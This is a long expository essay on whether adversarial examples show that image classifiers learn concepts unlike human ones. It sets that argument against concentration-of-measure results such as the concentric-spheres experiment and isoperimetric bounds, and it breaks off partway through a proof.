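# High-dimensional geometry and what adversarial examples show about learned concepts

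## The inference from adversarial examples to alien concepts, and the geometric reply

An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that people would label it as before, but a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. The best-known one is an altered photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took an image classifier called GoogLeNet and worked out, for each number in the image file, whether raising or lowering it would push the classifier towards a mistake. They then moved every number in that direction by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The two pictures look the same to a person. GoogLeNet labelled the altered one a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence according to Buckner (2020) in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*.

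Researchers measure how small a change to an image is by treating the image as a point in space. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image consists of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, which just means that the 3,072 numbers can vary independently. Every possible picture of that size has its own point, including pictures that look like television static. A classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label.

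Two measures of distance are commonly used in this space. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any one value. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale of 255, the ℓ∞ distance is about 0.03 and the ℓ2 distance is about 1.74. If only a single pixel changes, from black to white, the ℓ2 distance is almost the same, at 1.73, but the ℓ∞ distance is 1, the maximum possible. A claim that a change is "small" therefore needs to specify both the distance measure and the limit, which is written as ε in the literature.

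For CIFAR-10 the usual limit is ℓ∞ 8/255. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined a standard network that classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share of test images that stay correctly classified under every change up to the limit, was 0%. Training networks on attacked images, called adversarial training, can improve robust accuracy but has not removed the problem. The defended networks compared in *VanillaBench* (2026) had robust accuracies between 27% and 64% at the same limit, against 82% to 94% on unaltered images.

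### The argument that the concepts differ

Goodfellow and his co-authors already concluded that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade that passes for the real thing as long as visitors keep to the usual road. They also argued that a good classifier should ignore changes this small. An image file rounds every brightness value, so two images that differ by less than the rounding could be recordings of the same scene. If the classes are well separated, a classifier should give both images the same label.

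Philosophers have made the same inference. Freiesleben (2023) writes in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that adversarial attacks would be impossible if neural networks had learned "all and only human concepts". In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) use adversarial examples against colleagues who assume that a network picks up human concepts simply by learning to classify images. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger, writing in 2026 about reasons not to trust AI systems, goes further and counts their vulnerability to adversarial inputs as a primary piece of evidence that they have "alien concepts". He notes that the vulnerability persists even where a system otherwise seems to have grasped the concept well.

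A concept, for this purpose, is a way of sorting all possible inputs into members and non-members of a class. With that in hand, the concept-divergence argument runs as follows:

- **D1.** For almost every image that an ordinary trained network classifies correctly, another image lies a tiny distance away that the network classifies differently.
- **D2.** People would give the two images the same label.
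- **D3.** So the network and people sort some inputs differently, and they do so close to almost every ordinary image.
- **D4.** Anything that had learned the human concept would sort those inputs as people do.
- **D5.** So the network has learned some other concept.

D1 is hard to dispute for undefended networks, given robust accuracies of zero. D2 has exceptions. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a CIFAR-10 network with 73.71% robust accuracy, and a test of people on the attacked images that the network still misclassified. People also got many of those wrong, so a change within the usual limit can evidently sometimes spoil a picture for people as well as networks. A network's failure on a spoiled picture is no evidence about its concepts. This exception matters most for the most robust networks and little for a network that fails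 on every attacked image, because an attacker can fool that network without spoiling the picture.

The philosophical argument depends mainly on D4. One of Krueger's readers objected that perhaps the network and the person share a concept but differ in how their senses process the data. (To add an example, a colour-blind person may share our concept of a ripe tomato.) Krueger called this a good point and said he knew of no research on the question in those terms. The objection cannot arise if a concept is defined as a way of sorting inputs, because the network and the person sort them differently, whatever the internal cause. But that definition is a choice. Freiesleben, for one, also requires that someone who has learned a concept be able to use it, as a child who has learned addition can solve new sums.

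Researchers on AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, disagree about how far learned concepts diverge from human ones, and the concept of a tree is a convenient test case. On the optimistic view, the problem is that collections of labelled photographs are too limited, so a network trained on them learns patterns that predict the label but are not the ones people care about. If the network had pictures taken under many more conditions, as well as touch and perhaps sound, and could act on objects and observe the result, it would end up with roughly our concept of a tree, minus a few cultural extras such as Christmas trees. On the pessimistic view, a network can predict well without agreeing with people. It might become superb at filling in the hidden part of a picture and still group together things that look quite different to us, and nobody has a formal description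 of human similarity against which to check it. A pessimist can grant that richer data would probably produce a tree concept that people accept as theirs, and still doubt that the same would happen with something as contested as human values.

Both sides of this dispute assume that a network with adversarial examples lacks the human concept, so neither questions the inference from D1 to D5. They disagree about whether better data would give the network that concept.

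### How different the concepts are supposed to be

"Some other concept" can mean a concept slightly different from ours, or one so different that it hardly counts as a version of ours. These two conclusions require very different evidence.

Even without an attacker, the CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy sorts inputs differently from people, since it mislabels about one ordinary test image in nineteen. But people also differ from each other. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of adversarially trained classifiers gave different labels, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Any two participants agreed, on average, on 81.3% of the pictures they had both judged. Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, agreed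 with participants on 67.3%, where guessing would give 50%. These pictures are deliberately difficult, and the figures would be higher on ordinary photographs. Still, if people agree with each other only four times in five, exact identity is too strict a standard for sharing a concept. The gap between 81.3% and 67.3% shows that a network can resist small changes fairly well and still divide up its inputs differently from us. Adversarial examples may be one sign of a different concept, but their absence would not prove that the concept is shared.

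Freiesleben's remark about "all and only human concepts" supports only the claim that the set of concepts networks learn is not identical to the human set, and he doesn't take it further. He thinks networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. He also says that learning a concept comes in degrees, so a child who can add positive numbers but gets lost with negative ones has partly learned addition. He takes the panda example to show that networks often give features the wrong relative importance. Even if the fur has a gibbon-like texture, the animal's shape should outweigh it.

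Krueger's "alien concepts" and the Potemkin village are both claims that networks' concepts differ grossly from ours. So is the "exponential misalignment" of Salvatore and colleagues, who hold that networks confidently assign vast numbers of images to a class that no person would put there. This gross version of the claim is the one that would worry anyone who hoped a trained system had roughly understood what a bird is. It is intuitively persuasive mostly because of the second half of D3. A classifier with a mistake beside almost every photograph seems never to have had the concept at all, whereas one with an occasional mistake in a remote corner of the space seems to have nearly the right concept.

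### The geometric reply

The geometric reply targets that last intuition. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) observed that the usual explanations attribute adversarial examples to a flaw in the network's design or training, and they proposed one that needs no such flaw. They proved that, on the artificial task of telling apart points on two concentric spheres, any kind of classifier with a small but fixed error rate must have errors close to most inputs once the dimension is high. On that task, they wrote, vulnerability to small changes is "a logical consequence of the amount of test error observed".

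Stated generally, and more boldly than Gilmer and colleagues stated it, the reply is this:

- **G1.** In a high-dimensional space, any set that holds a non-negligible share of the probability lies a short distance from almost every point.
- **G2.** For any realistic classifier, the inputs it gets wrong form such a set, even if its concept is right apart from occasional slips.
- **G3.** So adversarial examples close to almost every input are unavoidable, for a classifier with the right concept as much as for one with an alien concept.
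- **G4.** Something that we would observe whether or not a hypothesis is true is no evidence for the hypothesis.
- **G5.** So adversarial examples are no evidence that a network's concepts differ from ours.

G1 conflicts with intuitions from low dimensions. On a sheet of paper, a blot covering 1% of the surface can sit in one corner, far from nearly everything else. According to G1, a region filling 1% of a space with thousands of dimensions cannot be so isolated.

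The geometric reply depends on the classifier making some errors, which means that the classifier does not sort inputs exactly as people do and the two concepts are not identical. The dispute is over whether having errors near every input implies having errors in a great many places. If G1 holds for photographs, a classifier could agree with people on 99.9% of natural images and still have an error close to nearly all of them. The ubiquity of adversarial examples would then be a fact about the space, and nobody could infer from it how much the two concepts disagree.

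G3 also doesn't specify the distance within which errors are unavoidable. Suppose geometry guarantees an error within some distance of most images, and an attacker finds errors at a tenth of that distance. The guarantee then explains why there are errors, but not why they are so close. With a better concept, a classifier's nearest errors might have been ten times further away, in which case finding them so close is evidence that the learned concept is wrong. G4 applies only if adversarial examples of the observed size are about as likely under the right concept as under the wrong one, which is a much stronger claim than that every classifier has some.

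Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, considers the worry that a network we think we have trained to recognise birds has instead learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace" that includes many obvious non-birds and excludes many obvious birds. Davis tentatively concludes that adversarial examples are mostly a matter of "non-robust features and high-dimensional geometry", and that better and perhaps costlier training can remedy them. This view rests largely on an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo. They took networks adversarially trained to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 10 and attacked them with changes of up to 30, on images that are typically about 130 apart. The changes that altered the networks' labels also altered the judgments of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of size 30 had no effect on people. After such training,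 the directions in which a network is easily misled seem to be at least partly those in which people are easily misled.

The geometric half of that diagnosis supports the geometric reply better than the half about non-robust features. If geometry forces adversarial examples on every classifier, people included, then they are no reason to suspect the network's concept in particular. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that non-robust features are patterns that predict the label well but that people do not use. A classifier that relies on patterns we cannot see seems to have a different concept from ours, though perhaps one that works well. Davis therefore makes a better case that the divergence between the network's concept and ours can be fixed than that no divergence exists.

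### Three definitions, and what "correct" can mean

People who state the geometric reply often add that it holds "even for a correct classifier". Whether that is true, or even possible, depends on what counts as an adversarial example, and Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use. Write *h*(*x*) for the label that the classifier gives to an input *x*, and *c*(*x*) for the ground truth, meaning the correct label, usually taken to be the one people would give. An attacker replaces *x* with a nearby input *x*′, at a distance of at most ε. The attack succeeds

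- under the **prediction-change** definition if *h*(*x*′) ≠ *h*(*x*), so that the classifier's label has changed;
- under the **corrupted-instance** definition if *h*(*x*′) ≠ *c*(*x*), so that the classifier's new label differs from the correct label of the original;
- under the **error-region** definition if *h*(*x*′) ≠ *c*(*x*′), so that the classifier is wrong about the new input. The error region is the set of all inputs on which the classifier's label differs from the ground truth.

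A toy case similar to the one that Diochnos and colleagues analyse shows how they differ. An input consists of two switches, and it belongs to the class if both are on. The attacker may flip one switch. If both start on and the attacker turns off the second, the correct label changes from "member" to "non-member". We can then compare a correct classifier, which checks both switches, with a faulty one that checks only the first.

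| Definition | Correct classifier: "member" becomes "non-member" | Faulty classifier: "member" both times |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | adversarial example | no adversarial example |
| Corrupted instance | adversarial example | no adversarial example |
| Error region | no adversarial example | adversarial example |

The first two definitions reverse the verdicts. Under them, the correct classifier fails, although it did what it should, and the faulty one passes because it ignored a change that mattered. These two definitions can also give different results from each other when the classifier is wrong about the original input. If that input has only its first switch on, the faulty classifier already classifies it as a member. This counts as a corrupted-instance failure even if the input is left unchanged, but not as a prediction change.

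A perfect classifier has an empty error region. Under the error-region definition, no attack on it can succeed at any distance, so Diochnos and colleagues assign it infinite robustness. Under the other two definitions, its robustness can be very poor, so the choice of definition is crucial in an argument about a perfect classifier. All three definitions agree if the classifier labels the original correctly and the correct label does not change within ε. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) points out that both conditions roughly hold for accurate classifiers and small changes, which is why people who work with images seldom need to say which definition they mean.

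Freiesleben claims that a network with all and only human concepts could not be attacked. This is true by definition if a successful attack must move the input into the error region. It is false if the attack only has to change the network's label, because even a perfect network changes its label whenever the correct label changes. The everyday notion of an adversarial example also requires that people would label the altered input as before. Under that notion, a classifier that agrees with people everywhere has, by definition, no adversarial examples in any number of dimensions.

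The phrase "even for a correct classifier" can be read in two ways. It may mean a nearly correct classifier, with a small error region. Or it may mean a perfectly correct classifier whose labels change within ε of most inputs. In that case the true labels change there too, so people should label the altered pictures differently, but people shown the altered panda clearly still see a panda. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use this distinction to sort the existing theorems. Theorems that rely on the error region apply only to imperfect classifiers. A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues counts changes in prediction instead, so it covers perfect classifiers, provided that the probability of each class is spread widely enough over the space.

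Each premise therefore needs its own test. "How concentration of measure puts small errors near almost every input" explains the mathematics behind G1 for classifiers with a small error region. "Theorems that cover every classifier, including a correct one" discusses the bolder reading of G3. G3 would fail for any data on which a robust classifier is possible, so "When a robust classifier exists" sets out the conditions for one, and "What has been measured on real images" compares those conditions with photographs. "How trained networks become vulnerable as dimension grows" bears on G4, since training might produce adversarial examples that the geometry would let a better classifier avoid. For the gross version of D5, the extent of the disagreement matters as much as its closeness, so "What networks accept as members of a class" covers inputs far from any photograph. "How much adversarial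 examples still say about concepts" discusses D4, the premise that sharing a concept means sorting these inputs alike.

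## How concentration of measure puts small errors near almost every input

Premise G1 of the geometric reply is that, in a high-dimensional space, any set with a non-negligible share of the probability lies close to almost every point. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, and they proved cases of it decades before anyone trained an image classifier. The "measure" of a set is its size, which here means the probability that a randomly drawn input falls in the set.

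The proofs all study the ε-expansion of a set of inputs, which is the set together with every point within a distance ε of it. If the set is a classifier's error region, its ε-expansion contains exactly those inputs from which an attacker who can move up to a distance ε can reach an error. The share of inputs open to attack is therefore the probability of the ε-expansion. How robust an imperfect classifier can be depends on how slowly a set of a given probability can grow as ε increases.

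### Growth on a sphere

Of all shapes in ordinary space that enclose a given volume, the ball has the smallest surface area. This is the classical isoperimetric inequality. The ball also grows least when a thin layer is added, because the layer's volume is roughly its thickness times the surface area. Paul Lévy found a version for sets on the surface of a sphere in any number of dimensions. There, the set of a given size that grows least is a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut, like the region north of some latitude.

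Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, combine Lévy's inequality with a bound on how fast a half sphere grows. On a sphere of radius 1 in *n* dimensions, with distance measured along the surface, the ε-expansion of any set covering at least half the sphere leaves out at most

√(π/8) · exp(−(*n* − 1)ε²/2)

of the surface. On a globe, where *n* is 3, a step of 0.1 is a little under six degrees of latitude. Expanding the northern hemisphere by that much takes it from 50% of the surface to 55%. In 3,072 dimensions, the same step leaves out less than one part in seven million.

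A point on the unit sphere has *n* coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√*n*, or 0.018 in 3,072 dimensions. Height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so nearly the whole surface lies within a few hundredths of the equator, wherever the poles are. The northern hemisphere already reaches the equator, so extending it by a few hundredths covers almost the whole sphere.

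Much the same is true of smaller sets. On a globe, a cap with 1% of the surface starts at about 78 degrees north. In 3,072 dimensions, it starts at about 2.4 degrees north. The cap has to extend almost to the equator because hardly any of the surface lies farther north. This is why it is misleading to picture a small set in high dimensions as a blot in the corner of a sheet of paper.

### The same calculation for Gaussian data

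The numbers are easiest to follow for Gaussian data, where each coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Write Φ(*t*) for the probability that one such draw falls below *t*, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse operation. For example, Φ(−2.33) is 0.01, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. Sudakov and Tsirelson in 1974 and Borell in 1975 proved that if a set has probability α, its ε-expansion in ℓ2 distance has probability at least

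Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε).

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) notes that only a half-space, the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary, grows this slowly.

Suppose that inputs have 3,072 coordinates, as CIFAR-10 images do, and follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Suppose also that a classifier gets 1% of them wrong, and that its errors are all the inputs whose first coordinate is below −2.33. Half of all inputs have a first coordinate below 0, so they are at most 2.33 from an error. Similarly, 99% of inputs have a first coordinate below 2.33, so they are within 4.65 of an error. This half-space is the best arrangement for a defender, because any other arrangement of the same 1% puts at least as many inputs within a given distance of an error.

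The distances to errors given so far would be the same if each input were a single number. The number of dimensions does change how far apart the inputs are from each other. The squared distance between two random inputs is a sum of 3,072 terms that average 2, so the distance is about √6,144, or 78, and it hardly varies from pair to pair. The inputs also lie in a thin shell at a nearly fixed distance from the origin, as *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) describes, and here that distance is about 55. If inputs were single numbers, two random draws would typically be about 1.4 apart, so an error 2.33 away from the middle would be further off than most other data. In 3,072 dimensions, 2.33 is about 3% of the typical distance between inputs.

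A better classifier gains surprisingly little:

| Error rate | Half of all inputs are within | 99% of inputs are within | First distance as a share of 78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.65 | 3.0% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 5.42 | 3.9% |
| one in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 | 6.1% |
| one in a trillion | 7.03 | 9.36 | 9.0% |

Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles the distance. To keep half of all inputs more than a tenth of the typical distance from any error, the classifier would need an error rate of around two in a thousand trillion. These distances assume the best possible arrangement of errors, so a real classifier's errors may be closer.

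Suppose photographs were pure static, with each brightness value varying independently around mid-grey with a standard deviation of a quarter of the full range. (A few values would fall outside the range, which doesn't matter here.) For a classifier with 1% error, half of all images would then lie within 0.58 of an error, and 99% within 1.16, in the units used for CIFAR-10. A change of 8/255 in every value has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. If photographs were like static, geometry would therefore account for errors at about the distances where attackers find them. The section "What has been measured on real images" covers whether photographs are enough like static for this explanation to apply.

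The theorem guarantees that most inputs are close to an error only if the data are spread over many directions and no single direction dominates, so having 3,072 coordinates is not enough by itself. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) extends the inequality to Gaussian data that vary more in some directions than in others. For ℓ2 distance, this means dividing ε by the largest standard deviation in any direction. Suppose that 3,071 directions have standard deviation 1 as before, and the last has standard deviation 20. Two typical inputs are now about 83 apart, hardly more than before. But a classifier can put its 1% of errors at the far end of the long direction, and then half of all inputs are at least 46 away from any error. The guaranteed distance has gone from 3% of the typical distance to more than half of it, with no change in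 the number of dimensions.

The choice of distance also matters. Under ℓ∞ distance, where the attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε, the half-space that depends only on the first coordinate still grows at the same slow rate, and half of all inputs are still at least 2.33 away from it. But two random inputs are only about 5 apart in ℓ∞ distance, because that is the largest gap in any one of their coordinates. An error almost half as far away as another random input is too distant to count as an adversarial example. For ordinary Gaussian data, the inequality therefore makes close errors unavoidable in ℓ2 distance but not in ℓ∞ distance, which is the one used for the usual 8/255 limit. A real classifier's error region may well depend on thousands of pixels, and many small changes can then add up to a large move towards it. That weakness would come from the classifier, since the geometry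 allows error regions without it.

### Two concentric spheres

The experiment in *Adversarial Spheres*, by Gilmer and colleagues, made this line of thought popular in machine learning. They wanted a task whose data they could describe completely, so they used two spheres in 500 dimensions, both centered at the origin, with radii 1 and 1.3. Each input is a random point on one of the spheres, chosen with equal probability, and the classifier has to tell which one. The correct concept is simple, since it depends only on whether the point's distance from the origin is nearer to 1 or to 1.3.

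Their first network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and was trained on 50 million points, with no repeats. It made no errors on 10 million new test points from each sphere. They then attacked it by starting from a random point and moving in whatever direction most increased the network's loss (the quantity training is meant to reduce), while keeping the distance from the origin fixed. This kept the true label the same and made the altered point as valid an input as the original. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

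The distance to an error depended heavily on dimension. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same kind of network in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually stopped finding errors, though it may have missed some. The average distance to an error settled at about 0.7 in 100 dimensions and 0.18 in 500.

To see what such a network gets wrong, they turned to a simpler one with a single hidden layer that squares its inputs. Its boundary between the two classes is always an ellipsoid centred on the origin. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, the boundary consists of the points where

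α₁*z*₁² + α₂*z*₂² + … + α₅₀₀*z*₅₀₀² = 1,

and each number α*ᵢ* fixes the length of one of the ellipsoid's 500 axes. The network is perfect if the whole ellipsoid fits between the two spheres, which happens exactly when every α*ᵢ* lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1.

With an unlimited supply of fresh training points, the network arrived at such an ellipsoid. All 500 axes were right, and there were no adversarial examples. With a training set of one million points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but 325 of the 500 axes had the wrong length. Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. (Another passage of the same paper gives 394 wrong axes and 10⁻¹¹ for a network trained on the same number of points. Either way, most of the axes were wrong, and nobody would ever come across an error by chance.)

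A classifier can be very accurate even when the lengths of its axes are badly wrong, because a random point's length is spread roughly evenly across all 500 directions. The errors from axes that are too long and axes that are too short then cancel out, and only their average matters. An attacker undoes the cancellation by shifting the point towards axes that are all too long or all too short.

More training didn't necessarily help either. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect ellipsoid and kept training it, the average loss fell but the worst-case loss rose steeply, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. Training lowers the average loss, in which a small gain on typical points can outweigh new errors on very rare ones.

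They then proved a bound that holds for any classifier on this task. If its accuracy on the inner sphere is *p*, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*n*. The proof uses the argument about caps. Among error regions of equal probability, a cap has the greatest average distance from points on the sphere, and in high dimensions a cap of fixed probability extends almost to the equator. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives an average distance of about 0.10.

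They compared this bound with 60 trained networks. These covered three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, each trained on five amounts of data from four starting points. The distances they measured were close to the largest that the error rates allowed. On this task, almost all of the networks' vulnerability followed from their having any errors at all, and the errors did not seem to be especially badly placed.

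However, the comparison omits the most accurate networks, because a million test points could not reveal their error rates. Networks trained on 10,000 points or more soon became this accurate. A rough calculation is possible for the first network, which made no errors on 10 million points from the inner sphere. Its error rate there is very probably below three in ten million, and for such a rate the bound permits an average distance of 0.22 or more. The measured distance was 0.18, and the true one may be smaller, since the attack may have missed closer errors. So for the most accurate networks, geometry may explain less of how close the errors are than the comparison suggests.

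This experiment is the main example for the geometric reply. The classifier's error rate was far too small to detect, yet it had errors near almost every point, and a theorem explains how that is possible. It would be a serious mistake to infer from those nearby errors that the network confuses the two spheres on a large share of inputs.

Yet the adversarial examples did reveal a real fault. The right concept was a sphere, but the network trained on a million points had learned an ellipsoid with most of its axes wrong. Testing on twenty million ordinary points did not reveal this, but the attack did. Gilmer and colleagues describe such a network as fundamentally "misunderstanding" its task. They calculate that in 2,000 dimensions a classifier could ignore 62% of the coordinates and still be wrong only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. This classifier lacks the concept if having it requires using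 the right rule, but has it almost perfectly if having it requires only sorting inputs correctly, weighted by how often they occur. The adversarial examples were good evidence that the learned rule differed from the right one, but not that the difference often causes errors.

The task does not make adversarial examples unavoidable, either. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) points out that the two spheres are perfectly separable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that makes almost no errors on them, attacked or not, even with a modest amount of training data. The paper explains that two random points on a sphere of radius *r* are almost always about *r*√2 apart. Points on the inner sphere are thus about 1.41 from each other and points on the outer sphere about 1.84, so a classifier can tell the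 spheres apart using the distances between points, which barely change when one point moves slightly.

### From spheres to any concentrated space

The argument about caps works only where somebody has identified the slowest-growing sets. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, removed this restriction. They use the error-region definition of an adversarial example, under which an attack succeeds only if the classifier is wrong about the altered input. Their result is easiest to state with a concentration function *h*(α, ε), which is the smallest probability that the ε-expansion of a set can have if the set itself has probability at least α. For Gaussian data and ℓ2 distance, *h*(α, ε) is the expression given earlier, Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε). In the form that Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, give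 to the theorem, it fits on one line:

adversarial risk at distance ε ≥ *h*(error rate, ε).

Adversarial risk is the share of inputs that have an error within ε. The theorem follows almost directly from this definition. The error region has probability equal to the error rate, so its expansion is at least as large as the smallest expansion of any set with that probability. The only difficulty is finding *h* for a given kind of data.

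Mathematicians have usually studied the growth of sets that hold at least half of the probability, but a classifier's error region may hold only 1%. In the original proof, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody extend this work to small sets with a short argument. Suppose that the error rate is 1%, and that expanding any set of probability at least one half by a distance *b* always leaves out less than 1% of the probability. If at least half of all inputs were further than *b* from every error, expanding the set of those inputs by *b* would leave out less than 1%, which is too little to contain the whole error region. Some error would then lie within *b* of one of those inputs, which is a contradiction. So more than half of all inputs lie within *b* of an error. Expanding this larger set by *b* shows that more than 99% of inputs lie within 2*b* of an error.

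This covers any data for which someone can bound the growth of large sets, and there are many such cases. A normal Lévy family is a sequence of spaces of growing dimension *n* in which expanding any set of probability at least one half by a distance *b* leaves out at most

*k*₁ · exp(−*k*₂*b*²*n*),

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants that do not depend on *n*. The distance must be on a scale where typical points are about 1 apart. Spheres, Gaussian data, uniformly distributed points in a cube or a ball, and random permutations all belong to such families. So do all product distributions, in which the coordinates are independent of each other, if distance is the number of coordinates that differ (the Hamming distance).

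In a normal Lévy family, a classifier with a fixed error rate has errors within a distance of order 1/√*n* from almost all inputs. Even if the error rate shrinks as the dimension grows, this distance still goes to zero unless the error rate shrinks exponentially fast.

The O(√*n*) distance in the paper's abstract grows with dimension while the other expression shrinks because the two use different scales. On each scale, the attacker's step shrinks like 1/√*n* relative to the typical distance between points. If typical points are 1 apart, the attacker needs a step of about 1/√*n*. For the Gaussian data above, typical points are about √(2*n*) apart and the attacker needs a constant step, such as 2.33. Under Hamming distance, typical points are about *n* apart, up to a constant factor, and the attacker needs about √*n*.

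Suppose an input is a string of 3,072 fair coin flips. Two random strings differ in about 1,536 places. Mahloujifar and his co-authors use an inequality of Talagrand's, which implies that the probability of a random string of length *n* being more than *b* changes away from a set *S* is at most exp(−*b*²/*n*) divided by the probability of *S*. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of strings, then changing at most 169 flips is enough to turn 99% of strings into errors. The same figure holds for biased coins, dice or any mixture of them, as long as the coordinates are independent. Because the inequality is so general, its bound is looser than necessary for fair coins, where the exact isoperimetric inequality lowers 169 to about 129.

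Independence is a strong condition, and neighbouring pixels of a photograph don't meet it. Some high-dimensional spaces also aren't concentrated. Suppose half of the data form one tight cluster and the other half form another cluster far away. Expanding the first cluster by ε takes in none of the second until ε is large enough to bridge the gap, whatever the number of dimensions. If a classifier made all its errors in one cluster, small changes to inputs in the other wouldn't cause errors. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody left open whether the space of images is concentrated, and two of them later studied the question in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*.

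These theorems also establish only that a nearby error exists, and an attacker has to find it. In 3,072 dimensions, a random step of the right length will almost never land in a half-space that holds 1% of the data, so the attacker needs the right direction. (The section "How trained networks become vulnerable as dimension grows" covers how networks behave under random noise.) *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) partly solves this problem with attacks that run in polynomial time, so the computation stays manageable as the dimension grows. The argument about concepts only requires that the errors exist, because a classifier gets an input wrong whether or not anyone finds that input.

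### Few errors and no errors

If data are concentrated in the relevant distance, any classifier with a modest error rate has errors close to most inputs. This is true whether the classifier applies the human concept but misclassifies 1% of inputs, or applies a different rule that disagrees with the human concept on 1% of inputs.

The distance to the errors is more informative than their presence, because a large distance guarantees a low error rate. For the Gaussian data, if half of all inputs have no error within 2.33, the error rate is at most 1%, and if half have no error within 4.75, it is at most one in a million. But the error rate can also be low when errors are very close to every input, because a tiny error region can be spread thinly through the space. The gross version of the concept-divergence argument therefore needs further evidence about how many mistakes there are.

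None of these theorems makes adversarial examples unavoidable for a perfectly correct concept, because a classifier with no errors has an empty error region, which leaves nothing to expand. Gilmer's bound covers accuracies *p* from 0.5 up to but not including 1, and as *p* approaches 1, Φ⁻¹(*p*) grows without limit, so the bound no longer restricts anything. In the general theorem, *h*(0, ε) is 0, so the theorem implies only that a perfect classifier's adversarial risk is at least zero, which is trivially true.

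Some later papers misstate what Gilmer and colleagues showed about concentric spheres. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, in their survey of earlier work, credit them with showing that "adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier". But Gilmer and colleagues exclude perfect accuracy from their theorem, and they report a network that reached the perfect solution and had no adversarial examples. They also distinguish their work from a theorem by Fawzi and colleagues that does cover perfect classifiers, explaining that they wanted to study how error rates relate to adversarial examples. The mistake may come from the word "optimal", since the bound does cover a classifier that arranges a given amount of error in the best possible way, but that classifier still makes errors.

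Theorems of this kind don't apply to a concept with no errors. If the ground truth is whatever label people in general would give, then people in general have no errors by definition, and the theorems can't apply to them. But an individual who disagrees with that label on 1% of inputs does have errors. If photographs were as concentrated as Gaussian data, that person would have an error close to almost every photograph, just as a network would, and nobody would say that the person had an alien concept of a bird.

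A classifier can also have an error rate of zero and still make errors, because the error rate counts only inputs that the data source actually produces. It could be right about every photograph a camera will ever take, and still be wrong about photographs with a faint added pattern that no camera would record. These errors could lie right beside every photograph. The theorems can't explain them, since they derive nearby errors from the probability of the error region, which here is zero. Gilmer and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their attack on the spheres, where the data source could have produced every altered point. Attacks on image classifiers aren't restricted in this way, and when the altered pictures would never occur naturally, the network's ordinary test error doesn't explain why the attack works. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep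 learning, concludes that the bound for spheres is "likely not by itself" enough to account for adversarial examples in practice.

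## Theorems that cover every classifier, including a correct one

The theorems so far apply only to classifiers that make some errors. Others start from the region that a classifier assigns to a class, so they also cover a classifier that makes no errors. Shafahi and colleagues proved one for points on a sphere and another for images. These two theorems are the main support for the claim that high dimension makes even a perfect classifier vulnerable.

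### Points on a sphere

Suppose that each class produces points on a sphere of radius 1, and that a classifier divides the whole sphere among its labels. At most one label can cover more than half of the sphere, so we can pick a class, say "bird", whose label covers half or less. The proof then takes four steps:

1. The points with any other label together cover at least half of the sphere.
2. By Lévy's inequality, the ε-expansion of this set leaves out very little of the sphere.
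3. A bird is safe from attack only if the classifier labels it "bird" and no point within ε has another label. The safe points are therefore exactly those that the expansion leaves out.
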